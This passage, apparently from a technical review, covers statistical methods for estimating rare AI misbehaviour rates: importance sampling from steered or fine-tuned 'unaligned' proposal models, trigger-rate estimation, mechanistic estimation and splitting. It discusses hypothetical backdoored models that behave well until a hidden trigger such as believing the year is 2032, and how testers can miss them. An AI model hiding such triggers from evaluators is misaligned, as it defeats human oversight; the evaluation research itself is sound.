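The right-hand side is an average over responses from the proposal. The tester can therefore draw N responses from the proposal, add up the weights w(x) = p(x)/q(x) of the bad ones, and divide by N. As long as the proposal can produce every bad response that the target can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions.

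Suppose the true elicitation probability is 1 in a million, the proposal misbehaves 10% of the time, and the proposal makes every bad response 100,000 times as likely as the target does, so every weight is 0.00001. A thousand responses sampled from the proposal will contain about 100 bad ones, and the estimate is then 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or 1 in a million. The number of bad responses has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the relative error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need about 110 million responses to get the same relative error.

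An ideal proposal would produce only bad responses, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so one response would be enough to calculate it exactly. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its probabilities depend on the number the tester is trying to find.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of a real proposal into two parts:

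(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the proposal's failure rate, and D is the variance of the weights among bad responses divided by the square of their mean. The first part is large when the proposal seldom misbehaves. The second part is large when the proposal makes some bad responses much more likely but not others. In the example, r is 0.1 and D is 0, because all bad responses have the same weight. If D were 1, the relative error from a thousand responses would rise from about 10% to 14%.

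### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the target fails in two ways, each with a probability of 5 in 10 million. It may comply openly with a harmful request, or begin with a refusal and then give the information anyway. The tester's proposal is a version of the model that has mostly stopped refusing. It complies openly 10% of the time, but it refuses and then helps only once in 10 million responses.

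A response that openly complies has an importance weight of 0.000005, and one that refuses before helping has a weight of 5. In 9,999 of every 10,000 runs of a thousand responses, no response refuses before helping. The tester then estimates a failure rate of about 5 in 10 million, half the true value, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.1 to 5.9 in 10 million. In the remaining run, a single response with a weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times too high. The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare large overestimate balances the many small underestimates.

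The tester would need 30 million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the second kind of failure once, and 250 million to bring the true relative error down to 10%. Plain sampling would need 100 million for the same accuracy, so it is more efficient than sampling from this proposal.

A poor proposal therefore usually gives an estimate that is too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. The estimate is never negative and equals the true value on average, so it can exceed 20 times the true value in at most 5% of runs. This means the tester can be 95% confident that the true value is at least a twentieth of the estimate, however bad the proposal is. The estimate gives no similar guaranteed upper bound.

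A tester can cap the weights at 2 by drawing each response from the unaltered target with probability one half, and otherwise from the proposal. The probability of any response is then at least half its probability under the target. But if a kind of failure doesn't appear in N responses, the rule of three only limits its rate in this mixture to 3/N, and so its rate under the target to 6/N. For a thousand responses that limit is 0.6%, or 6,000 times the elicitation probability in the example. As with oversampled traffic, a much lower bound requires an assumption, in this case that the proposal covers every kind of failure.

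### Long responses and effective sample size

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the importance weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the target gives every token of a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. If every probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.000035. The product doesn't include the prompt's tokens, as Yang and colleagues point out, but it does include the model's private reasoning, even if the grader reads only the final answer.

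Ratios above and below 1 partly cancel, but the weights still spread out as responses get longer. Testers measure the spread with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. A hundred equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one weight is far larger than the sum of the others, the effective sample size is close to 1.

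If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 10% on each token. If the weights are also log-normal, the effective share of the sample is e^(−0.01 × length), with length in tokens.

| Length of response | Effective share of the sample | Bad responses needed to equal 100 with equal weights |
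|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 61% | 165 |
| 100 tokens | 37% | 272 |
| 400 tokens | 1.8% | 5,460 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.005% | 2.2 million |

A proposal that works well for sentence-long responses can thus be useless for page-long ones, even if it differs from the target by the same amount at every token.

A low effective sample size is a reliable warning that the estimate is poor, but a high one can occur even when the samples have missed an important kind of failure. In the example with two kinds of failure, nearly every run contains about 100 openly compliant responses with identical weights, so their effective sample size is the highest possible, 100. With enough responses to include the second kind in its proper proportion, the effective sample size as a share of the failures sampled would fall from 100% to about 4 in a million. The statistic is calculated only from the weights of responses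 that the proposal produced, and a missed failure has a large weight because the proposal hardly ever produces it. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented distribution in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the failure region. Most batches of samples miss the other side, so the weights look much more even than they are.

Testers can look for gaps in the proposal by calculating the weights of known failures, even ones the proposal never produced. They might collect these failures from earlier models or from people trying to break the current one. If all the failures of one kind have weights far above those in the sample, the proposal probably produces that kind too rarely. Testers can also make a second estimate with a very different proposal. If the two estimates differ by more than their error bars, the lower one is probably missing some failures. Neither check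 can reveal a kind of failure that is absent from the collection and from both proposals.

### Steering a model to misbehave

Angell and colleagues built proposals for the five openly available models that they had sampled 10,000 times per request. They used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) without retraining it. Comparing each model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests gave them a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often.

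A strongly steered model misbehaves more but also writes differently from the target, which spreads out the weights. Angell and colleagues therefore bring the proposal back towards the target in two ways:

- At each token, they mix the steered model's probabilities with the target's.
- After a chosen number of tokens, they let the target finish the response. The tokens it writes have a ratio of exactly 1, so they add nothing to the spread of the weights.

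Mixing at each token is a weaker safeguard than drawing whole responses from the target half of the time. With a half-and-half mix, the target's probability can still be up to twice the proposal's at every token, so the weight can reach 1,024 after ten tokens and about a million after twenty. Switching back to the target early limits this growth, but helps only if a response that begins badly tends to continue badly under the target.

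The tester has to choose the strength of the steering, the proportions of the mix and the switching point. Angell and colleagues chose them with the cross-entropy method. They generated responses under many random settings, then picked the setting that made the bad responses most likely. They weighted each bad response by its importance weight, so that the failures most natural to the target counted most. They did this with a tenth of the requests and used the resulting proposal for all of them.

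### How accurate the steered proposals were

With a thousand responses or fewer per request, the estimates generally agreed with the reference rates from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues estimate that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling, with about 500 enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. They found similar reductions for flattering the user and for inventing facts, testing each behavior with 20 leading questions on two models. The reduction was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

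The references limit what this comparison can establish. One failure in 10,000 samples gives a reference of 1 in 10,000, but it is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The researchers also excluded every request whose reference was zero. Based on their counts of harmful answers, that would remove about 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The method would be most useful for these excluded requests.

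The exclusion also distorts the comparison for the remaining requests. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 samples, and if it does, its reference is at least ten times too high. An importance-sampling estimate below the reference may therefore be correct, or it may be too low because the proposal missed a kind of failure. The researchers also raised all estimates below 1 in a million to that value, so an estimate of 1 in a trillion for a request whose reference is 1 in 10,000 would appear wrong by a factor of 100 instead of 100 million.

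Some of the published estimates are far too low to check against the references. For the question "How can I make someone feel inferior because of their gender?", the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion. Plain sampling would need about 600 billion responses to have a 95% chance of producing one failure at that rate. The estimate means that Phi-4 would almost never give the harmful answers that the steered model gave. Phi-4 may give other harmful answers more often. For Qwen2.5-7B the estimate is 0.0, although a model sampled at temperature 1 gives every possible response some probability.

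### Training a proposal without examples of failure

Steering needs examples that separate good behaviour from bad, and tuning the settings needs actual failures. For very rare behaviours, finding these failures is the problem the tester set out to solve. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with Iterative Unalignment, which makes the proposal by changing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, not the importance weights).

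Almost no early response contains a failure, so a yes-or-no grader gives the training nothing to learn from. The method replaces the grader during training with a surrogate, which is a score that changes smoothly as the model's weights change. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that word at each position, which the tester can calculate even if the word never appears. Training repeats these steps:

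1. The current proposal writes 128 responses.
2. The software calculates the surrogate and a penalty for each response. The penalty measures how far the proposal's token probabilities have moved from the target's.
3. It adjusts the proposal's weights to raise the surrogate minus the penalty.
4. It strengthens the penalty if the effective sample size is below a set level, and relaxes it if it is above.

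At first the software aims for an effective sample size, calculated over all the responses, of 0.5% of the batch. Once at least 10% of the responses show the event, it calculates the effective sample size over only those responses and raises the goal to 10%. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal repeats a few easy failures and the estimated rate is too low, but if it is too strong, the proposal produces hardly any failures. Training stops after 300 rounds. The tester then samples new responses from the proposal and uses the real grader to calculate the estimate.

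The surrogate doesn't have to match the misbehaviour exactly. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate that rewards only the delete command. The proposal would also produce harmless failed attempts, but the grader would score those as zero, so they would only waste samples. A surrogate that ignored one way of deleting data would be worse, because the penalty can't restore a kind of failure that the surrogate leaves out. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained a proposal to produce one word and used it for events that also involved other words. The error grew as the events moved further from that word.

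### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

To test the method, Yang and colleagues needed rare events with known probabilities. In most of their 319 events, a particular token appeared in a short continuation of a fixed prompt, such as "Once upon a time". For these events, they added up the probability that the model gave the token at each step, stopping if it appeared, instead of counting its appearances. Every ordinary response therefore helped estimate the probability of every token, including tokens it didn't contain. With about a million responses, they estimated the probability of a 4-in-a-billion event to within 1%.

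They measured accuracy by the 95th percentile of the error on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so a value of 1 means that 95% of repeated estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. Mean squared error, the more usual measure, can favor underestimates, because an estimate of zero has a squared relative error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has 81. For one token with a probability near 1 in 10 billion, the estimates were scattered and systematically low, yet the method's greatest improvement over plain sampling in mean squared error was on this token.

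The table gives averages for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters. The standard is that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, and the times include training.

| Length of output | Responses, Iterative Unalignment | Responses, plain sampling | Computing time, Iterative Unalignment | Computing time, plain sampling | Saving in time |
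|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 4 minutes | 4.7 days | 1,750 times |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 11 minutes | 12 days | 1,660 times |
| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 37 minutes | 25 days | 949 times |

When estimates had to be more accurate, up to within a factor of about three, the average saving was still more than 800-fold. With 128 responses after training, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 for events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million.

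The saving is largest for the rarest events because training takes a fixed amount of compute, equal to about 46,000 plain responses on GPT-2 Small. Plain sampling needs about 3 responses divided by the event's probability to meet the factor-of-ten standard, so it takes less compute for events much more common than 1 in 15,000. The researchers also trained a separate proposal for each event, on one prompt per model. A tester who wanted an average over a thousand user queries might have to train a thousand proposals, though one proposal might work for similar queries, as it did for Angell and colleagues.

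The method saved less computing time when an event could happen in several ways. Yang and colleagues tested five events that required three given words in a fixed order and five that allowed any order. For the rarest fixed-order event, with a probability of about 1 in a million, the method cut computing time by a factor of 35. For the rarest any-order event, at about 4 in a million, the factor was 11. Both savings are smaller than those in the table, partly because these events are more common. The any-order saving is probably the smaller of the two because the proposal has to produce all six possible orders of the words.

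The largest model tested, Gemma-2, has about 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers tried it only on ten-token outputs. It needed about four times as many responses as GPT-2 Small to meet the same standard. The researchers attribute the small scale to the compute needed to repeat each estimate many times for hundreds of events.

Neither research team has shown accurate estimates for serious misbehaviour at the rates that matter after release. Angell and colleagues studied real harmful answers, but their reference probabilities stop at 1 in 10,000. Yang and colleagues have reliable reference probabilities down to 1 in a billion, but mostly for single words. They left activation steering with example failures out of their comparison, so we have no direct test of the two methods on the same events. However, they trained a version of their own method that only adds a steering vector at each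 layer. It lost more of its advantage than the full version as they required greater accuracy, which suggests that changing the weights gives a better proposal distribution.

### What a tester needs

The tester has to calculate the probability of each response under both models, using the released product's sampling settings, such as a lower temperature or the removal of unlikely tokens. Building a proposal by steering or training also requires the model's weights. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside researchers usually have it only for openly available ones. Angell and colleagues suggest, however, that it may be possible to build proposals from output probabilities and control over how a response begins.

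The method also needs a grader, but importance sampling makes the grader's false positives easier to manage. The grader that produced about 1,000 false flags in a million plain tests would produce only about one in a thousand responses from a proposal that misbehaves 10% of the time. It would also flag about 100 real failures, and a person can read all the flagged responses in a day. This check is necessary because a harmless response can have a weight near 1. A single false flag on such a response would raise the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the true value in the worked example.

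Failures that the grader misses still lower the estimate. Measuring the grader's sensitivity on the proposal's failures may overstate it, because an altered model may misbehave more blatantly than the target does.

Coverage is the hardest requirement to check, and it depends on the definition of the behaviour. A proposal trained to produce open compliance may give poor coverage under a broader definition that includes hints and partial answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that estimates from a proposal may fail when the definition changes. Its method samples only from the target, so it can reuse the same responses for a new definition.

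For agents and long conversations, the probabilities of user and tool replies cancel out of the importance weight if the same simulation produces those replies under both models. The weight still multiplies together a probability ratio for every token the model itself writes. An agent may write thousands of tokens in one run, while the longest outputs in the tests by Yang and colleagues had 50.

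## Estimating the share of inputs that trigger a behaviour

Importance sampling over responses can't help with the trigger model, whose failures depend entirely on the input. For a model like that, the tester has to estimate what share of inputs trigger the misbehaviour, although a random sample of inputs will probably contain none that do.

Wu and Hilton began this line of work for language models in 2024, after Stefan Webb and colleagues studied a similar problem for image classifiers in 2019. Wu and Hilton define the rate over an input distribution, D, that the tester can specify formally, for example as a program that generates inputs. The tester can make D broader than the model's present use, so that it gives at least a tiny probability to any input the model might meet. An estimate above zero would then be a warning sign that the model behaves well in training and badly later. This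 works only if the behaviour is defined so strictly that no model would meet the definition by accident.

### The test on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. The "misbehaviour" was outputting one particular token, such as "tree". Their eight input distributions included hexadecimal strings, code, random Spanish and a prompt of the form "A for … R for …". Each input had between 21 and 34 tokens, drawn independently of one another, so even the "English" inputs were strings of unconnected words.

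For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton measured reference rates for up to 256 target tokens using 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion. A token with a rate of 1 in a billion, the lowest they used, turned up only about four times, so its reference rate could easily be wrong by half. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 2^16 (65,536) model calls, and plain sampling with that budget would nearly always find nothing. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and fixed them before trying the other four, where the results were similar.

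### Two methods that search for triggers

Two of the four methods use importance sampling over inputs. Both rely on logits, the scores a model computes for every possible next token before it picks the highest-scoring one.

*Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* changes the probability of each input token separately.

1. The software draws 256 inputs, at first from D itself.
2. For each input it calculates the gradient of the target token's logit. This approximates how much the logit would rise if a different token stood at a given position. Averaging over the batch gives a score s for every token at every position.
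3. It multiplies each token's original probability by e^(s/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A lower value of the setting T concentrates the proposal on the highest-scoring tokens.
4. It draws the next batch from this proposal and updates the scores, for 256 batches in all. The final estimate is the average of the batches' importance-sampling estimates.

This method adds up the effects of single tokens, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens of the input are the same.

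*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* uses a proposal that multiplies each whole input's probability under D by e^(logit/T), where the logit is the target token's. Sampling from this proposal directly is infeasible, because rescaling it exactly would require a sum over every possible input, so the method takes a random walk through the inputs instead. At each step it picks a position at random and suggests a new token there, favouring tokens that the gradient indicates will raise the logit. It then accepts or rejects the change using a rule that ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits inputs in proportion to their probability under the proposal. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and used the next 2,048.

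The suggestion step comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated search for jailbreaks. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding bad inputs can be turned into an estimator this way if the tester can calculate the importance weights. As with proposals from altered models, if all the walks stay near one kind of trigger, the estimate will leave out the others.

### Two methods that extrapolate from ordinary inputs

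Wu and Hilton call the other approach activation extrapolation. This method runs the model on inputs from D, records its activations, and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the target token. It can give an estimate even if none of those inputs triggers the behaviour.

The simpler method, *Gaussian Logit Difference*, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap reaches zero. Suppose the average gap is 12 and the standard deviation is 2. Zero is then six standard deviations from the average, which gives a probability of about one in a billion. If the standard deviation is really 2.2, the probability is one in 40 million, so a 10% error in the standard deviation changes the estimate 25-fold. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a slightly more flexible formula,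 with constants chosen to fit the reference rates.

*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* makes a weaker assumption about the shape of the distribution.

1. The software runs the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and records the final activations, the 512 numbers from which the model calculates its logits.
2. It transforms these numbers so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. It finds the shortest step from the average activation to a point where the model would output the target token, and takes the direction of that step.
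4. It splits each recorded activation into a part a along this direction and a part b containing everything else.
5. It treats a and b as independent and combines every a with every b. This makes n² synthetic activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

The method gets 4.3 billion synthetic samples, as many as Wu and Hilton's reference runs used, from 65,536 model calls. The software sorts the values of a so that it can count the successes without checking every pair.

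The gain depends on how evenly the two parts, a and b, contribute to the behaviour. Wu and Hilton calculate it for normally distributed parts. If a and b contribute equally, estimating a behaviour with probability p takes about p^(−1/2) model calls, or 32,000 for 1 in a billion. If b counts twice as much as a, it takes about p^(−5/9), or 100,000. If only one part matters, the method does no better than plain sampling and takes about a billion.

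### How to score estimates of very small numbers

Squared error is a poor way to compare such estimates because the most common behaviours dominate it. Overestimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 by 10% gives a squared error of 10⁻¹². Overestimating a rate of 1 in a billion by a factor of 100 gives a squared error only about a hundredth as large.

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. If p is the reference rate and q is the estimate,

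loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two numbers and is 0 when the estimate is right. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, so underestimates, which make a model look safer than it is, are penalised more than overestimates by the same factor. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that when the rate is uncertain, reporting its expected value minimises the expected loss. Squared error on the logarithms of the rates does not have this property.

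Several of the methods often return an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x by ax^c + b, choosing the three constants to fit the reference rates of the other target tokens in the same distribution. A tester facing an unknown rate would seldom have such reference rates and would be left with the raw estimates, which would be less accurate than the adjusted ones that Wu and Hilton scored.

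### The ranking

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row is the loss from always guessing the best single constant, which stands in for plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
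| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods on average. The order was almost the same when Wu and Hilton scored the methods on the logarithms of the rates, which gives scores that are easier to interpret. By this measure, the typical estimate on the four-layer model was wrong by a factor of about 5 for Metropolis–Hastings, 9 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 14 for the constant.

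The token-by-token method was best on the smallest model and fell behind as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The gap was clearest for the "A for … R for …" prompt on the four-layer model, where Metropolis–Hastings had a loss of 0.55 and the token-by-token method had a loss of 2.30.

The ranking was different on random Spanish, where Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat Metropolis–Hastings on all three models. Quadratic Logit Decomposition also needs much less computation when there are many behaviours to check, because it can reuse the same 65,536 runs for every target token. The search methods need new runs for each target, about 17 million in total for 256 targets, and also have to calculate gradients. A 2026 method that reaches rare events in stages has since improved on these results.

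### When nobody can find a trigger

Wu and Hilton still prefer extrapolation, even though it performed worse. A search-based estimate is zero whenever the search finds no trigger, and the most worrying triggers may be the hardest to find. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice the inconsistencies and keep behaving well.

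Search is bound to fail in some cases, such as with the cryptographic function SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given string is computationally infeasible, but estimating the probability of that string is easy because the outputs behave as if they were random. Extrapolation also offers a new way to train models. Training a model to lower a search-based estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find bad inputs and train on them. Training it to lower an extrapolated estimate would require no bad inputs.

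The argument against relying on search is sound, but the experiment couldn't test it. Every target token had turned up in the random inputs that produced the reference rates, so every one had triggers that sampling could find. A trigger that nobody can find has no reference rate to check an extrapolated estimate against. The SHA-256 example works because cryptographers designed the function to look random, whereas a model that checks for 2032 isn't behaving randomly.

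Quadratic Logit Decomposition would probably miss such a model too. It uses only the last set of activations, so if the check for 2032 leaves no trace there on ordinary inputs, recombining the recorded parts won't produce one. Hilton hopes for methods that look at the intermediate layers. He imagines a model that behaves badly when three neurons fire together, each of which checks one detail, such as the president's name. A tester could randomise those details, find that each neuron sometimes fires, and learn that the combination is possible without ever producing it. The resulting probability would apply to the randomised documents, not to the real 2032, when all three details would be right in nearly every conversation.

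### What the independence assumption costs

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how much assuming independence can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, all three hold for one input in 10^18. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate each condition's probability, and multiplying the three estimates gives a rough probability for the catastrophe.

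In the same example, if the conditions tend to occur together, so that all three hold for one input in a billion, the estimate is too low by a factor of a billion. The three million samples would almost certainly not reveal the mistake, since they would have only about a 0.3% chance of containing a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the samples alone support an upper bound of about 1 in a million, and any lower estimate depends on the assumption that the conditions are independent.

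Quadratic Logit Decomposition assumes that its two parts are independent but ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated quantities can still take extreme values on the same inputs, and rare events depend on extreme values. Wu and Hilton tested how much this limits the method by giving it many more samples than its budget allowed. More samples reduce the effect of an uneven split between the parts, but not the effect of wrongly assuming independence. The method improved and then levelled off, still behind the search methods, so the assumption was limiting it.

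More computing therefore won't make the estimate more accurate, and the tester doesn't know whether it is too high or too low. An importance-sampling estimate does approach the true rate with more samples, as long as the proposal distribution covers every kind of trigger.

### Estimating a rate without running the model

The Alignment Research Center has since gone back to simpler networks to study when reasoning from a network's weights can replace sampling. *Competing with sampling* sets out the center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any network, some method that works from the network's structure should estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computing, provided the method is also given a short explanation of that structure. The explanation need not make sense to a person, because only the estimating algorithm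 uses it.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this on untrained networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (Hilton is a co-author, but this is a different Wu.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each number. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks had random weights, and their inputs were lists of random, normally distributed numbers rather than text.

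Cumulant propagation follows the distribution of the activations through the network. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero.

1. The software starts with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly.
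2. At each weight matrix, it calculates the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights.
3. At each fixed function, it approximates the function by a sum of polynomials and uses these to estimate the new cumulants, up to a chosen order K.
4. At the last layer, it reads off the estimated mean.

For a network with n neurons in each layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. With K = 2, the calculation takes about as much computation as running n samples and is about as accurate as n² samples, ignoring constant factors that depend on the depth. At a width of 256 neurons, the best versions needed about a thousandth of the arithmetic of sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions with K = 4 did worse than sampling. The savings are only in arithmetic operations, and the unoptimised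 code often takes longer to run than sampling.

In the test most similar to estimating a misbehaviour rate, Wu and colleagues took a network with four hidden layers and replaced its last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The network's expected output is then the probability of a rare event. With the computing needed to run 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Plain sampling would need more than six million samples for the same accuracy. The method outperformed every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about 1 in 57 million.

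### What has carried over to trained models

Cumulant propagation depends on the weights being random. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from a normal distribution and tracks the simplest departures from it, but that training can make particular complicated departures important, so it is no longer safe to ignore the high-order cumulants. The organisation therefore did not expect the method to work even on a network with one hidden layer and only its second layer of weights trained. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on a different approach to that case.

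A few small experiments have used the method for training. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues used a version limited to means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using their estimates in place of samples. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Neither result shows that the method can estimate a rare event in a trained network better than sampling can. Hilton acknowledged in 2025 that his group had not demonstrated the matching sampling principle in realistic transformers.

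Depth makes estimation difficult even in untrained networks. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center started a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to improve its estimators for random networks. According to the contest page, the existing methods break down as networks get deeper, and estimators for trained networks are "remarkably hard" to produce. After a warm-up round on networks with 8 layers, the organisers moved to 32.

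For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center plans to get the missing explanation from the training run. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes software that would detect structure as training adds it to a model and pass it to the estimator as advice. The weights alone may not be enough because, according to Hilton, there may be no efficient way to tell from them whether a network contains a hidden trigger. An outside tester who received only the finished model would then lack the advice the estimator needs. The developer could produce it, but *Competing with sampling* allows that step to use as much computing as the training itself.

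## Reaching rare events in stages

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common steps. It requires a score that rises as a sample gets closer to failure. The tester sets increasing levels on this score, with failure at the top, and writes the failure's probability as a product:

P(failure) = P(reaching level 1) × P(reaching level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failing, given the level below).

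Suppose there are six levels and the sixth is failure. If a tenth of all responses reach the first level, and a tenth of the responses that reach each level also reach the next, the failure rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

1. The tester samples 1,000 responses and keeps the 100 or so that reach level 1.
2. The tester makes ten copies of each and changes the copies, for example by having the model rewrite the second half. Any change that takes a copy back below level 1 is undone.
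3. About 100 of the new 1,000 reach level 2. The tester copies and changes these, and continues up to level 6.

The estimate is the product of the six observed fractions and takes about 6,000 rollouts. Each fraction has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. These add up to 0.054, and the square root gives a relative error of about 23% for the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million rollouts for the same accuracy, and 6,000 plain rollouts would have only a 0.6% chance of including a failure. At a rate of one in a billion, splitting needs only three more levels and 3,000 more rollouts, and the relative error rises to 28%.

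These figures assume that the samples at each level are independent and typical of all the responses that reach it, and that the number of samples stays steady from level to level. Making five copies of each survivor instead of ten would leave only about 31 samples for the last level, while making 20 would produce 32,000. According to *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026), a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues favoured keeping the number stable.

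*Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces splitting to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. Adaptive versions set each level from the samples, for example at the score that the highest-scoring tenth exceed. Webb and colleagues used an adaptive version on image classifiers in 2019. Classifiers suit the method because they give every label a numerical score, so a tester can see when a wrong label's score is getting closer to the right one's.

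### When the score doesn't rise before the failure

Many failures of language models have no score that shows how close a response came to failing. If a grader only answers yes or no, all of the first 1,000 responses will probably score zero, and the tester can't tell which ones to copy.

The ideal score for an unfinished response is the probability that it will end in failure. Yang and colleagues explain why nobody can calculate it exactly. GPT-2 Small can produce about 10^47 different ten-token responses, and before the first token, the ideal score is the same failure rate the tester is trying to estimate. A tester could train a model to predict failure, but would first have to find enough failures to train it on.

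A rough score can work if it rises early enough, but it may rise for only some kinds of failure. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes a customer's data, and the score counts the permissions the agent has acquired. The score would rise before a deletion that required extra permissions, but not before one caused by a mistyped command.

### When the copies stay alike

Copies of the same response also have to diverge. If they never change, no sample will score higher than the best of the first 1,000. If they change only a little, they remain correlated and the estimate is less precise. With ten copies per survivor and a correlation of 0.5 between copies, 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 180 independent ones, and the relative error in the example rises from 23% to about 51%. The real error would be larger because samples are also correlated across levels.

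Small changes can also miss whole kinds of failure. If all the survivors are rude refusals, rewriting their endings may never produce a polite answer that gives dangerous advice, even if such answers score just as high. The estimate is then usually too low, as it is when a proposal misses a kind of failure.

This affects upper bounds too. Suppose 1,000 samples reach level 5 in the example and none of them fails. The rule of three limits the last fraction to 0.3%, which would put the failure rate below about 3 in 100 million. But that bound holds only if the samples represent every kind of response that reaches level 5, and the tester can't tell from the samples alone whether they do.

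### Rewriting responses with a Markov chain

Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each response is a modified version of the one before. They push the chain towards high scores and strengthen the push in ten stages, instead of setting levels. At each step, the software cuts the current response at some point and has the model write a new ending. It accepts every change that raises the score. If a change lowers the score, the software accepts it with a probability that shrinks as the drop or the push gets larger.

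Conference slides by Dorman and colleagues use the automated readability index, a rough measure of how hard a text is to read, as the score in one example. The chain moves from "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which scores −3.86, to "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26. The next proposal replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and scores 0.91. The software accepts it with probability 0.87, which corresponds to a push of 0.1 per point. With a push of 1 per point, the probability would be about 0.26.

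The researchers then combine the samples from all the stages with 200,000 plain samples and reweight them to estimate how often the unaltered model reaches each score. The method needs only the model's completions, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model if they can have the model continue a partial response.

The tests used TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on children's stories, and they mostly used one prompt about a rhinoceros. One score was readability, because a children's storyteller fails if its text is very difficult to read. The other was the probability that the model assigns to its own response. The chains and plain sampling each generated about 400 million tokens per score. The chains found responses with far more extreme scores than plain sampling did, and many of the hardest to read repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times.

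The only independent check on the rates was the plain sample of about 4.2 million responses, which can't confirm anything much rarer than one in a million. For rarer events, Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from the full chains with estimates from their first halves. Some estimates for extreme scores changed by about their own size, so the researchers trust them only to the right order of magnitude. In their slides, they claim a 100-million-fold improvement over plain sampling. To check a gain of that size, they would need 100 million times as many plain samples.

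### The dispute over rarer events

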